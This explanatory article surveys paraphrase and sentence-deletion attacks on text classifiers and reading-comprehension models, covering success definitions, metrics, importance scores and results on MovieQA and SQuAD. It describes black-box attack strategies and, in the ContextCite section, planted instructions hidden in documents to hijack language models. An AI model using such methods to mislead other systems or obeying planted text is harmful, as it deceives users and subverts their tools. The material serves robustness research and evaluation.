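# Paraphrase and important-sentence deletion attacks on text classifiers and question-answering models

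## Two ways to edit a text and test a model

A paraphrase attack rewords part of a text to change a model's output while trying to keep the text's meaning. Important-sentence deletion removes the sentence scored as most important to the output. Researchers use both to test text classifiers and question-answering models. They run the model under attack, called the target model, on the original and edited texts and compare the outputs. The comparison alone doesn't show whether a changed output is a mistake, because the edit may also have changed the correct output.

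### The tasks and their scores

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list. For example, a sentiment classifier labels a film review positive or negative, and a phishing filter labels an email malicious or legitimate. Most classifiers compute a probability for every label and output the most probable one. Accuracy is the share of test texts to which the classifier gives the correct label, as judged by people.

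In multiple-choice reading comprehension, a model answers a question from a given passage by picking one of several options. Tapaswi, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *MovieQA*, collected 14,944 such questions about 408 films, each with one correct answer and four wrong ones. Their annotators worked from plot synopses and marked the evidence sentences for each question, meaning the smallest set of sentences a person needs to answer it. Blohm, Jagfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, counted an average of 1.15 evidence sentences per question in the training set, so one sentence is usually enough to answer a question.

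Multiple-choice answers are also scored by accuracy, and random guessing among five options scores 20% on average. The wrong options in MovieQA are hard to rule out on sight because many are facts from the same paragraph. Tapaswi and colleagues gave people 200 questions without showing them the story. These people scored 27.6%, or 24.7% after the researchers excluded questions that revealed the film.

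In the span-marking form, the model gets no answer options and has to mark the part of the passage that answers the question. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD*, the best-known dataset of this kind, from 536 Wikipedia articles. One passage describes precipitation as water vapour that condenses and falls under gravity. When asked what causes precipitation to fall, the model should mark "gravity".

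Two people may mark slightly different spans and both be right, so SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If *P* is the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, and *R* is the share of words in the reference that also occur in the model's answer, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

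Both scores ignore punctuation and articles. If the reference is "monsoon trough" and the answer is "movement of the monsoon trough", two of the answer's four counted words occur in the reference, so *P* = 0.5, and both reference words occur in the answer, so *R* = 1. Exact match is 0 and F1 is about 0.67. When a question has several reference answers, the highest score is used. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 in the original test, and most of their mismatches came from extra words like "movement of".

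Systems passed a human F1 score of 91.22 on version 1.1 of the dataset in September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Attack results from 2017 therefore come from systems that still scored below people on unedited passages.

### When an edited text counts as adversarial

The idea of an adversarial example comes largely from image recognition, where noise too faint for a person to see could change a classifier's output. Because the noise was invisible, nobody could argue that the correct label had changed too. Text has no equivalent to this invisible noise. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different sequences of words are never indistinguishable, and that published attacks have defined success differently.

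A usable definition needs three conditions. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's output on a text *x*, and *y*(*x*) for the correct output. An edit that turns *x* into *x*′ produces an adversarial text when

*f*(*x*) = *y*(*x*), *y*(*x*′) = *y*(*x*), and *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*(*x*′).

An edit is label-preserving if a careful reader would still give the original label or answer. A model fails the test if it was right before such an edit and wrong after it.

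The middle condition is the hardest to enforce, because only a reader can check it and attacks try thousands of edits. Morris and colleagues define a successful attack as one that fools the model and satisfies a set of constraints, such as keeping the meaning and the grammar. An edit that keeps the meaning usually keeps the correct output, but not always. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning and can change the correct label. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) adds the case of a sentence on the border between two sentiments, where a small edit may change the sentiment and the classifier is right to change its output.

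An attack on a film-review classifier can count as successful whether or not the edit changes the review's sentiment, as two examples from Morris and colleagues show. One attack changed "film" to "films" in a review that told readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. The classifier switched from negative to positive, though no reader would relabel the review. Another attack turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier switched from positive to negative, as a person might well do. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) attributes cases like the second to a flaw in the similarity measure that let the edit through, not in the classifier.

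### Where does Sam marry Rosie?

*A Compare-Aggregate Model for Matching Text Sequences* (Wang and Jiang, 2016) gives an example from MovieQA that works for both kinds of edit. The question is "Where does Sam marry Rosie?", and the options are Grey Havens, Gondor, the Shire, Erebor and Mordor. In the plot excerpt, Aragorn becomes King of Gondor, takes Arwen as his queen and bows before Frodo and the other Hobbits. The evidence sentence follows: "The Hobbits return to the Shire where Sam marries Rosie Cotton."

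Suppose an attacker rewords it as "Sam weds Rosie Cotton in the Shire after the Hobbits get back." A careful reader would still answer "the Shire". If the model now answers "Gondor", it has made a mistake, and the edited excerpt is an adversarial text. But the attacker could also write "The Hobbits go home and Sam marries Rosie Cotton", a fair summary that keeps most of the meaning but leaves out the answer, "the Shire".

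If the sentence is deleted instead, Gondor is the only one of the five options that the excerpt still mentions, and nothing in the excerpt says where the wedding takes place. Someone who knows the story will still answer the Shire, so the right answer depends on whether outside knowledge counts. *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (2023) required annotators to "rely exclusively on" the paragraph when judging whether it contained the answer. Under that rule, the careful reader should decline to answer.

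The excerpt supports none of the options, but the multiple-choice format doesn't let the model decline to answer. If the experimenter keeps the original answer key, Gondor counts as an error and the Shire counts as correct, even though the model could only have remembered or guessed it.

Other datasets do reward declining to answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 questions to SQuAD that the paragraph does not answer. On these, abstaining scores 1 and any other response scores 0. The models tested estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained when that probability passed a threshold. The question writers also had to make sure that the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer, and roughly half of all wrong responses, from people and from systems, matched it exactly. In the shortened excerpt, Gondor would be the plausible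 wrong answer. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, lists MuSiQue, a dataset still closer to the deletion test. Its questions take several steps to answer, and its builders made half of them unanswerable by removing supporting paragraphs, then corrected the answer key to match.

However, deleting a sentence does not always remove the answer. If a later line of the synopsis mentioned the wedding feast in the Shire, the text would still contain the right answer. Partial clues can also be enough. One human reader still answered 55% of 20 MovieQA questions correctly after Blohm and colleagues had deleted the key sentence for each. Even questions written to be unanswerable sometimes have answers. When Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang inspected 100 of theirs, they found 7 that the paragraph did answer. So someone has to check what the remaining text supports for each item.

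### Oversensitivity and overstability

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, distinguish two ways a model can fail when its input changes. An oversensitive model changes its output even though the meaning is the same, as when invisible noise fools an image classifier. An overstable model treats two inputs as the same despite a difference that matters. In their example, such a model fails to distinguish a sentence stating that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 from one stating that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881, which has nearly the same words but different facts.

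Their own attack targeted overstability. They ended each passage with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The passage named John Elway, and the added sentence mentioned a quarterback Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The system changed its answer from Elway to Dean. The average F1 across sixteen systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human readers lost only 3.4 points on a version of the attack that added one such sentence chosen at random.

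In the Jeff Dean case, the system's output changed, but its matching of question to sentence was too stable. It accepted a sentence about the wrong game as readily as one about the right game. A changed output therefore doesn't prove oversensitivity unless we also know how the edit affected the meaning.

Jia and Liang call paraphrase the direct analogue of image noise, so a paraphrase attack tests for oversensitivity if the paraphrase preserves the original meaning. They avoided it because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Deletion tests for oversensitivity only when the remaining text still supports the answer. Otherwise, it tests whether the model's output reflects the loss of support, and keeping the old answer may be a mistake.

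| Edit to the passage | Careful reader, using the passage alone | Model keeps "the Shire" | Model switches to "Gondor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence sentence reworded, place kept | The Shire | Correct | Oversensitivity |
| Evidence sentence deleted, another sentence gives the place | The Shire | Correct | Oversensitivity |
| Evidence sentence deleted, nothing else gives the place | No answer | Overstability, or outside knowledge | Unsupported guess |

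In the bottom row, the output alone is not enough to distinguish overstability from outside knowledge. A model may pick the Shire because it hardly used the passage, or because its training data included the plot of *The Lord of the Rings*.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker also needs to find the sentence to edit, and how they can do this depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can inspect the model's weights, its gradients (how fast the output changes as the input changes slightly) and its attention (how heavily it weights different parts of the text). Blohm and colleagues used this access to find the plot sentence with the highest attention. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit texts and observe outputs. They could remove one sentence at a time and record how far the model's probability for its original output falls, which is the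 leave-one-out score.

Some black-box systems return probabilities, while others return only a label or an answer, which gives the attacker no sign of whether a failed edit came close. One of Jia and Liang's attacks needed probabilities and up to thousands of queries per question, another needed only a few queries, and a third needed none. An attacker can also build texts against one model and use them on another. Passages that Jia and Liang optimised against an ensemble of Match-LSTM models lowered the F1 of a single BiDAF model from 75.5 to 40.2. Attacking the BiDAF model directly did not lower it much further, to 34.3, so keeping a model's internals secret gave little protection in that case.

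### Two rates from the same ten items

Attack papers mostly report accuracy under attack, attack success rate, or both. For example, if a model answers eight of ten questions correctly on the original text, the attacker skips the two that the model already gets wrong and edits the other eight.

| Items | Original text | After the attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Right | Wrong | Attack succeeds |
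| 7 and 8 | Right | Right | Attack fails |
| 9 and 10 | Wrong | Wrong (no edit) | Attacker skips the item |

Accuracy under attack is the share of all test items that the model still gets right, here 2 of 10, or 20%. Attack success rate is the share of attacked items on which the attack succeeds, here 6 of 8, or 75%. When the success rate is counted this way, accuracy under attack equals original accuracy times one minus the success rate, here 0.8 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.2.

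Neither figure can replace the other. A weaker model might answer only four of the same ten questions correctly, then get two of those four wrong under attack. Its accuracy under attack would also be 20%, but the attack's success rate would be 50%, which is lower than against the stronger model.

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports a case with the same structure, in which one attack had 25 successes, 418 failures and 55 skipped emails. Original accuracy was 443 out of 498 (88.96%), accuracy under attack was 418 out of 498 (83.94%), and the success rate was 25 out of 443 (5.64%).

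Some papers define attack success rate differently. *TextDecepter* (2020) subtracts accuracy after the attack from original accuracy, which would give 60 instead of 75 for the ten invented items. On span-marking tasks, Jia and Liang average F1 over the edited items, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit.

These figures are usually calculated using the original answer key. Suppose a reader checks the six successes and finds that two of the paraphrases changed the correct answer. Counting the attack as failed on those two items lowers the success rate from 75% to 50% and raises accuracy under attack from 20% to 40%. With deletion, the correction can be much larger. If the deleted sentence was the only support for the answer on all six items, none of the six edited passages is an adversarial text, and the 75% measures only how often the model's answer depended on that sentence.

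## How the important sentence is found

An attacker who may edit only one sentence usually scores each sentence by how much it affects the target model's output, then edits the one with the highest score. The four common scores require different kinds of access to the model, and for the same text they can rank its sentences differently. All four measure importance to the model, so the top-scoring sentence may not be the evidence sentence.

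Below, *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model assigns to its original output when its input is the text *x*, and *s* is one sentence of that text.

### Four scores

Transformers, the type of model behind BERT (a 2018 language model from Google) and current chatbots, process text in layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute weights for how heavily each word draws on the others. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) averages these weights over all heads and layers. A sentence's attention score is the total weight that the answer's words place on the sentence's words. One run of the model is enough to score every sentence, but the attacker needs white-box access. A high score shows that the model drew on the sentence somewhere in its computation, but not that the output would change without it.

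Gradients also need white-box access. The model represents each word *i* as a list of numbers *e*ᵢ, and the attacker computes the gradient with respect to those numbers. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, an attack on sentiment and toxicity classifiers, used gradients to rank words. For a whole sentence, Cohen-Wang and colleagues add up the absolute values of the gradient over all its words:

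gradient score(*s*) = Σ ‖∂ log *p*(*x*) / ∂*e*ᵢ‖₁, summed over the words *i* in *s*.

Gradient scoring takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Because the score ignores the gradient's sign, a sentence that counts against the model's output can score as high as one that supports it. The gradient also describes the effect of a tiny change to the text, whereas deleting a sentence is a large change.

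The leave-one-out score measures deletion directly:

leave-one-out score(*s*) = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *s*).

The attacker has to run the model once on the full text and once for each sentence. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, apply the same idea to single words. If deleting a word changes the label, they also add the rise in the new label's probability to the score. For example, if "negative" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and "positive" rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Scoring every word takes many queries in long texts. Their whole attack on BERT, including the search for replacement words, averaged 166 queries on film reviews of about 20 words and 4,403 on news articles of about 885 words.

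Li and colleagues query the classifier fewer times in their black-box attack by choosing sentences first. They feed each sentence to the classifier alone and use *p*(*s*) as its score. They drop any sentence that the classifier labels differently from the full text, sort the rest from highest to lowest score, and only then use leave-one-out scores to rank the words within each sentence. They reason that most sentences in a review report facts and only a few express the opinion.

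Judging each sentence alone works badly when sentences depend on each other. In "Everyone told me this was a masterpiece. They were wrong," the first sentence looks positive on its own, so the attack would drop it, and the second doesn't mention a film. In reading comprehension, the model might have relied on "He married her there," but that sentence can't answer a question without the ones before it.

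| Score | What the attacker computes | Access | Runs for *n* sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Total attention from the answer to the words of *s* | White-box | 1 |
| Gradient size | Total size of the gradient over the words of *s* | White-box | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Leave-one-out | *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *s*) | Black-box, with probabilities | *n* + 1 |
| Sentence alone | *p*(*s*) | Black-box, with probabilities | *n* + 1 |

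A word-level experiment shows most clearly how much the ranking helps an attack. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) reports attacks on a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy under attack was 7.9% when the attack started with the most important words, 20.2% when it took words in random order, and 27.2% when it started with the least important. The attack also changed more words in the worse orders, 15.0% when it started with the least important compared with 8.8% when it started with the most important. Even a bad ranking left the classifier right on only about a quarter of the items, because the attack could keep changing words until something worked. An attacker limited to one sentence can't keep trying in this way, so a bad ranking should weaken the attack more.

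### A review that makes the same complaint twice

Consider an invented review that a classifier labels negative:

1. The photography is beautiful.
2. The acting is dreadful.
3. The cast gives one terrible performance after another.
4. The ending drags a little.

Suppose the classifier adds up points for "negative". Praise for the photography counts −2 and the slow ending counts 1. A complaint about the acting counts 5, but repeating it adds only 0.2. The classifier turns the total *z* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)). The full review totals 4.2 points, so the probability of "negative" is 0.985.

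Deleting sentence 2 or sentence 3 alone removes only 0.2 points and lowers the probability slightly, to 0.982. Deleting both leaves a score of −1 and a probability of 0.269, so the label flips to positive. A careful reader might also relabel the remaining text, since it praises the photography and complains only mildly about the ending.

The points don't determine the attention weights or gradients, so the table uses assumed values for both. Each sentence's gradient size is proportional to the points it adds or removes when the other sentences are present.

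| Sentence | Attention (assumed) | Gradient size (assumed) | Leave-one-out | Sentence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Photography | 0.15 | **2.0** | −0.013 | 0.119 (dropped) |
| 2. Acting | **0.40** | 0.2 | 0.003 | **0.993** |
| 3. Acting again | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.003 | **0.993** |
| 4. Ending | 0.10 | 1.0 | **0.024** | 0.731 |

With these numbers, attention ranks sentence 2 first, and the sentence-alone score ties the two acting complaints for first. The gradient ranks the sentence about the photography first, although deleting it makes the classifier more certain that the review is negative. Leave-one-out ranks the sentence about the slow ending first.

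None of these single deletions flips the label. If the attacker can delete two sentences, attention and the sentence-alone score select both acting complaints, and deleting them flips the label. Leave-one-out selects the sentence about the ending and one acting complaint, and deleting those leaves the probability of "negative" at 0.953. Leave-one-out misses the repeated evidence because deleting one acting complaint leaves the other in place.

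An attacker could instead test every pair of sentences. That takes 6 runs for this review but 435 for a text of 30 sentences, and testing every group of three in the longer text would take 4,060. Recomputing the leave-one-out scores after each deletion takes fewer runs on a long text. In this review, though, an attacker using that method would make three deletions (the ending, then each acting complaint) when two are enough.

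Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) give a real example with single words in *Double Trouble*. A BERT classifier labelled "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age" as positive. They removed each of the seven words in turn, and the label always stayed positive with a confidence of 1.0, so every word has a leave-one-out score of zero to the precision shown. Log-odds would separate a probability of 0.999 from one of 0.9999 and might produce a ranking, but no single deletion came close to changing the label.

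The same pattern holds on average. Deleting one token (a word or piece of a word) lowered accuracy by 3.52 points on film reviews and by 1.10 points on the much longer texts of MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. Deleting an average of about half the tokens at once lowered accuracy by 16.38 points on the film reviews and by 17.85 points on MultiRC.

Repeated evidence may not fully explain the result. Without "entertaining", the example reads "Enormously for moviegoers of any age", which contains little praise. The classifier may have treated the remaining words as praise, or it may give high confidence to some ungrammatical sentences.

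### Importance or oddity?

Classifiers usually learn from complete texts. A text with a part removed is unlike the training data, or "out-of-distribution", so the output may change because the text is unusual rather than because the missing part was important.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make this objection more precise. They accept that, for one trained model, the deletion caused the change in output, but they question what determines the output on the damaged text. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then scores each word by replacing it with a special mask symbol. Every score depends on the model's output for a lone mask symbol, which never appeared in the training data. That output comes largely from the model's random starting weights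 and training settings, so a second training run on the same data could give different scores, although people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from the data.

This problem matters to a tester who concludes that the deleted sentence was important. It also matters to an attacker who uses deletion to choose a sentence to paraphrase, because the paraphrased text won't be missing a sentence. It doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants a different label. The problem is probably milder for whole sentences than for words, since a review with one sentence missing is still grammatical. Hase and colleagues and Pham and colleagues removed words or tokens in their experiments, so their results don't measure how much milder it is.

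A language model can propose words to fill the gap left by a deleted word. The score then compares the original output with the average output over those proposals, weighted by their probability under the language model. In tests by Pham and colleagues, this was no better than plain deletion, known as leave-one-out. They removed the 10% of words with the highest scores from the training and test reviews, then retrained the classifier. The better a score identifies important words, the further accuracy should fall. Accuracy fell from 92.62% to 74.59% with leave-one-out scores, 76.22% with gap-filling and 89.22% with randomly chosen words. When they removed 20% or 30% of the words, leave-one-out and gap-filling did not differ significantly.

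Gap-filling fails partly because the language model often puts the original word back. BERT restored the missing word about 49% of the time in film reviews and 65% in MultiRC. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", it gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The filled text is almost always the same as the original, so "hot" scores near zero however the classifier uses it. The score stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer. Repeated evidence could make this worse for whole sentences. If a language model fills the gap left by "The acting is dreadful" while sentence 3 is still there, it may well write another complaint about the acting.

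The earlier evidence for gap-filling came from a test that also filled gaps with BERT. Pham and colleagues found that gap-filling scores did better than plain deletion on that test but worse on one that deleted words, so each test favoured the score that edited the text in the same way. This is a reason to score by deletion when planning a deletion attack. Gap-filling did help a little with LIME, a method that removes many words at once and so damages the text much more.

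Hase and colleagues also compared ways of removing words. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured the model's accuracy. Accuracy was highest when they hid the words from the model's attention or replaced them with the mask symbol. Filling the gaps with words regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method. Some of that drop may not come from the text being odd, since a filled-in word can reverse the sentiment of a review.

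Their own solution is to train the model on damaged texts. For every training text, they add a copy that keeps only 5% to 50% of the tokens and has the same label. This raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points and almost removed the differences between deletion methods. It lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points.

Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the method removes all influence of the random starting weights. An outside attacker can't retrain the target model, as the method requires, and a tester who does so is then studying a different model. The damaged copies keep their labels after the words that justified them are removed, which could teach the model to give the same answer without evidence.

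That last problem makes one of Hase and colleagues' results hard to interpret. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, they used a random search to find the words whose deletion lowered the model's confidence most. Confidence fell by an average of 55.78 points for ordinary models and 31.62 for models trained on damaged texts. They take such differences as a sign of how much the oddness of damaged texts had inflated the scores. But the fall would also be smaller if a model had learned to keep its label when evidence disappears.

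### Scoring the sentences behind a language model's answer

Large language models write their answers as free text, often from documents supplied with the question. Context attribution means finding the parts of those documents that led to an answer. The scores work as before, except that *p*(*x*) is now the probability that the model repeats its original answer word for word. Cohen-Wang and colleagues separate sentences that cause an answer from sentences that support it. If the model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, that sentence caused the answer without supporting it. Their method looks for the sentences that cause an answer, which a deletion attack also has to find.

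ContextCite works in three steps:

1. Make random copies of the document, each keeping any given sentence with probability one half.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the log-odds of the original answer.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present. Each sentence's weight in the formula is its score.

The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. This suits the problem because usually only a few sentences affect an answer, and it keeps the number of runs low. One example with 98 sentences uses 32 random copies, while leave-one-out would need 99 runs.

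Random copies also help with repeated evidence. In the invented review, the points are already log-odds, so the weights can easily be worked out by fitting the formula to all 16 possible subsets without LASSO's penalty. Sentence 2 adds 5 points in the half of the subsets that lack sentence 3 and 0.2 points in the other half, so its weight is 2.6. Sentence 3 gets the same weight, the ending gets 1 and the photography gets −2. The two acting complaints now rank first. Their weights add up to 5.2, the number of points lost when both are deleted, but deleting only one of them loses 0.2 points, far less than its weight of 2.6.

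Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran two tests of how well the rankings predict the effect of deleting sentences. In the first, they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the fall in the log-probability of the answer. In the second, they deleted random sets of sentences and compared the predicted order of the effects with the actual order. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three question-answering and summarisation datasets, and two small models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradient size, similarity of meaning and leave-one-out. Exact leave-one-out tries deleting each sentence in turn, so no method can beat it at choosing a single sentence, and others can do better only when deleting several. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so it is a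 risky choice for an untested model.

Planted sentences give a further check, because the experimenter knows what should have changed the answer. ContextCite ranked the instruction hidden in the document first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. In 20 handmade attacks on Phi-3-mini, it ranked the instruction first in 90% and among the top three in all of them. In another set, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, not to the planted text. This looked like a miss, but the model also refused when the planted text was absent.

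Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, instead make leave-one-out itself cheaper. They use three main shortcuts:

- **Reusing computation.** The text before a deleted sentence is unchanged, so the model needn't process it again. This made scoring about 1.6 times faster.
- **Starting with paragraphs.** They delete whole paragraphs first, then score sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most.
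- **Using a smaller model.** A small model from the same family computes the scores for the large model's answer.

Together, these shortcuts can make scoring more than 300 times faster. Liu and colleagues tested them on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the target. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with the target's own scores, and those from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. Paragraph scores correlated at 0.97 with the sum of their sentences' scores, so sentence effects mostly added up within a paragraph.

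However, these tests measure accuracy against exact leave-one-out, so AttriBoT shares that method's weakness with repeated evidence. If two paragraphs state the same fact, deleting either one alone may barely change the answer, and the search could discard both before scoring any sentences.

An attacker who sees only the target's written answer could also use the small-model shortcut, giving that answer to a smaller open model and ranking the sentences without any probabilities from the target. Liu and colleagues used only smaller models from the target's family, so their correlations don't show how well this would work against a target with no smaller open model in its family.

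## Deleting the important sentence in reading comprehension

In 2018, Blohm and colleagues deleted the sentence their models gave the most attention in each MovieQA plot, and accuracy fell from above 80% to about 32%. But in other experiments, models gave the same answers even without the words or sentences that justified them.

### Attention over words and over sentences

The models extend Wang and Jiang's compare-aggregate model, which compares a plot with the question and with each answer option. Wang and Jiang ran all the plot's sentences together, whereas Blohm and colleagues process the plot at two levels:

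1. Word-level attention matches the words of each plot sentence with similar words in the question and in each option.
2. The model compares the matched words and condenses the results into one list of numbers per sentence.
3. Sentence-level attention repeats the process with whole sentences in place of words and produces a score for each option. The model picks the option with the highest score.

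The attack uses the attention weights from the third step.

They built two versions of the model, which condense the comparisons differently. The CNN (convolutional neural network) detects patterns in runs of one, three or five words, wherever they occur. The LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, processes the words in order and carries information forward. They trained eleven models of each kind from different random starting weights and combined the predictions of the best nine by voting. On the 1,958 validation questions, the CNN ensemble scored 82.58% and the LSTM ensemble 84.37%. On the test questions, the LSTM ensemble scored 85.12%, about five points above the best earlier result.

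MovieQA's annotators had marked the evidence sentences, so Blohm and colleagues could check whether the models' attention focused on them. Both kinds of model gave the evidence the most attention in about 71% of validation questions. The figure was about 80% for questions the models answered correctly and 35% for those they got wrong.

### How far accuracy fell

With the most attended sentence deleted, the CNN ensemble scored 32.07% and the LSTM ensemble 32.17%. Random guessing would give 20%, and people who hadn't seen the story did only a little better than that.

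The published percentages allow a rough check of how much the models relied on the evidence sentence. For the average single CNN model, they imply this breakdown of the validation questions before the deletion:

| | Evidence ranked first | Another sentence ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 64.0% | 15.1% |
| Answered wrongly | 7.5% | 13.4% |

If the model guessed at random whenever it lost the evidence and otherwise answered as before, it would score 0.2 × 71.5% + 15.1% = 29.4%. The measured average was 31.59%. For the LSTM models, the same calculation gives 31.2%, and the measured average was 32.61%. So accuracy fell about as far as it would for models that depended almost entirely on the evidence sentence. Other combinations of lost and gained answers could produce the same totals, so the match is only suggestive.

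Blohm and colleagues report no control that deletes a different sentence, so part of the drop in accuracy, though probably a small part, could come from losing any sentence. In a related test, they kept the most attended sentence but replaced its most attended words with random ones. When they replaced ten or more words, accuracy fell to about 30%, almost the same as when they deleted the whole sentence.

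The 50-point fall shows that the models usually based their answers on the right sentence, as a reading-comprehension model should. A model that ignored the plot and answered from the options alone would have scored the same after the deletion. MovieQA doesn't let a model decline to answer, so a wrong choice after the deletion is a mistake only if the rest of the plot still supports the right answer. The size of the fall therefore doesn't measure how often the models made mistakes.

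### The human comparison

One author tested whether the remaining text was enough to answer the questions by trying 20 randomly chosen ones, each about a different plot, after the team had deleted the sentence containing the answer. The author got 11 right (55%), nine with reasonable confidence from information elsewhere in the plot and two by guessing. Blohm and colleagues conclude that the models are weak where the answer is less obvious.

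Twenty questions are too few to measure the gap. The 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 20 is about 34% to 74%, which starts barely above the models' 32%. The annotator was also an author, may have known the dataset or some of the films, and reported spending a lot of time and effort on the answers.

The annotator's passages were also always missing the sentence with the answer, while the models' passages were missing the sentence the models attended to most. That was the sentence with the answer in only about 71% of questions, so in many of the others the passage still contained it. This favours the models, and deleting the same sentences for both might have shown a wider gap.

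Both scores can be adjusted for guessing. If the annotator guessed on the eleven questions they were not confident about, they would get 2.2 right on average, close to the actual two. That leaves nine of the 20 questions, or 45%, that the annotator could work out. A model that works out 15% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 32%. The comparison of 45% with 15% rests on one person and 20 questions, but it suggests that some of the edited plots supported the right answer and that the models missed it.

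One way to answer without the key sentence is to eliminate wrong answers. In a separate study, a human reader answered 50 questions that the CNN models had gotten wrong when given the full plot. Blohm and colleagues judged that 44% of these questions required elimination or similar rules of thumb.

### Questions cut down to a word or two

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, looked for cases where a model keeps its answer when it should not. Their method, input reduction, shortens the question and leaves the passage unchanged. It repeatedly removes the word that matters least to the model's output, as long as the output stays the same. To measure how much each word matters, they use the gradient to estimate its leave-one-out score, keeping the sign. They try several orders of removal to find the shortest question.

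One SQuAD question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The DrQA model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. After input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

In a second example, the passage gives the practice grounds of two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, and the question is where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The procedure removed "Broncos" first because it had the lowest importance score. Without that word, no reader could tell which team the question was about, but the model still chose the Broncos' ground, with probabilities of about 0.9 for the start and end of the answer span.

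The reduced SQuAD questions averaged 2.27 words. Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers the original or reduced versions of 200 questions that the model had answered correctly. The workers' F1 was 80.58 on the originals and 31.72 on the reduced questions. Choosing between a reduced question and one shortened at random to the same length, they preferred the reduced one only 53.7% of the time.

DrQA's unchanged answers are a case of overstability, but the procedure keeps only deletions that leave the answer unchanged, so it can't measure how often an answer survives an ordinary deletion. DrQA also couldn't decline to answer, and one-word questions are far from anything in its training data. Its high confidence is harder to justify, because a model could have spread its probability over several spans. When Feng and colleagues trained the model to be uncertain on reduced questions, the shortest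 questions that kept the answer grew to an average of 4.97 words, and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't fall.

### Passages without grammar or word order

Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, damaged the passage instead. They trained BERT on ten datasets, five with span-marking questions and five with multiple choice, then applied twelve kinds of edit to the questions or passages at test time. These are the average results for five edits to the passage, including a further test that removed it altogether:

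| Edit to the passage | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the order of the sentences | 95.4% |
| Keep content words, drop words like "the" and "of" | 89.2% |
| Shuffle the words within each sentence | 78.5% |
| Keep only the sentences most similar to the question | 69.6% |
| Drop the whole passage (multiple choice only) | 67.2% |

A model that still scores high after an edit isn't always at fault. Sugawara and colleagues took 20 questions each from SQuAD and RACE, a set of exam questions, and checked whether a person could still find a reason for the answer. With only content words left, people could find one for all 20 SQuAD questions and 19 of the 20 RACE questions. Keeping the answer was therefore correct in nearly all these cases, and the 89.2% figure is better evidence that the questions require little grammar than that the model is at fault.

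With all the words of each RACE passage shuffled, people could solve only 30% of the sampled questions, while the model answered 75% correctly. The model also scored 41.0% on RACE with no passage, against 25% by chance, so the questions and options contain clues to the answer. Some correct answers in a multiple-choice deletion test will therefore survive the deletion, and running the model without the passage shows how many to expect.

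Sugawara and colleagues point out that if a model still answers correctly after an edit, the question can be answered without the missing material, but if it fails, another model or a person might still succeed. The same applies to the MovieQA result, where the models needed the deleted sentence but the annotator could answer nine questions without it.

### Removing evidence from a language model's context

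Researchers now run deletion tests on large language models that answer from documents in the prompt. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds these documents. A correct answer after deletion could come from the remaining text, from what the model learned in training, or from a guess.

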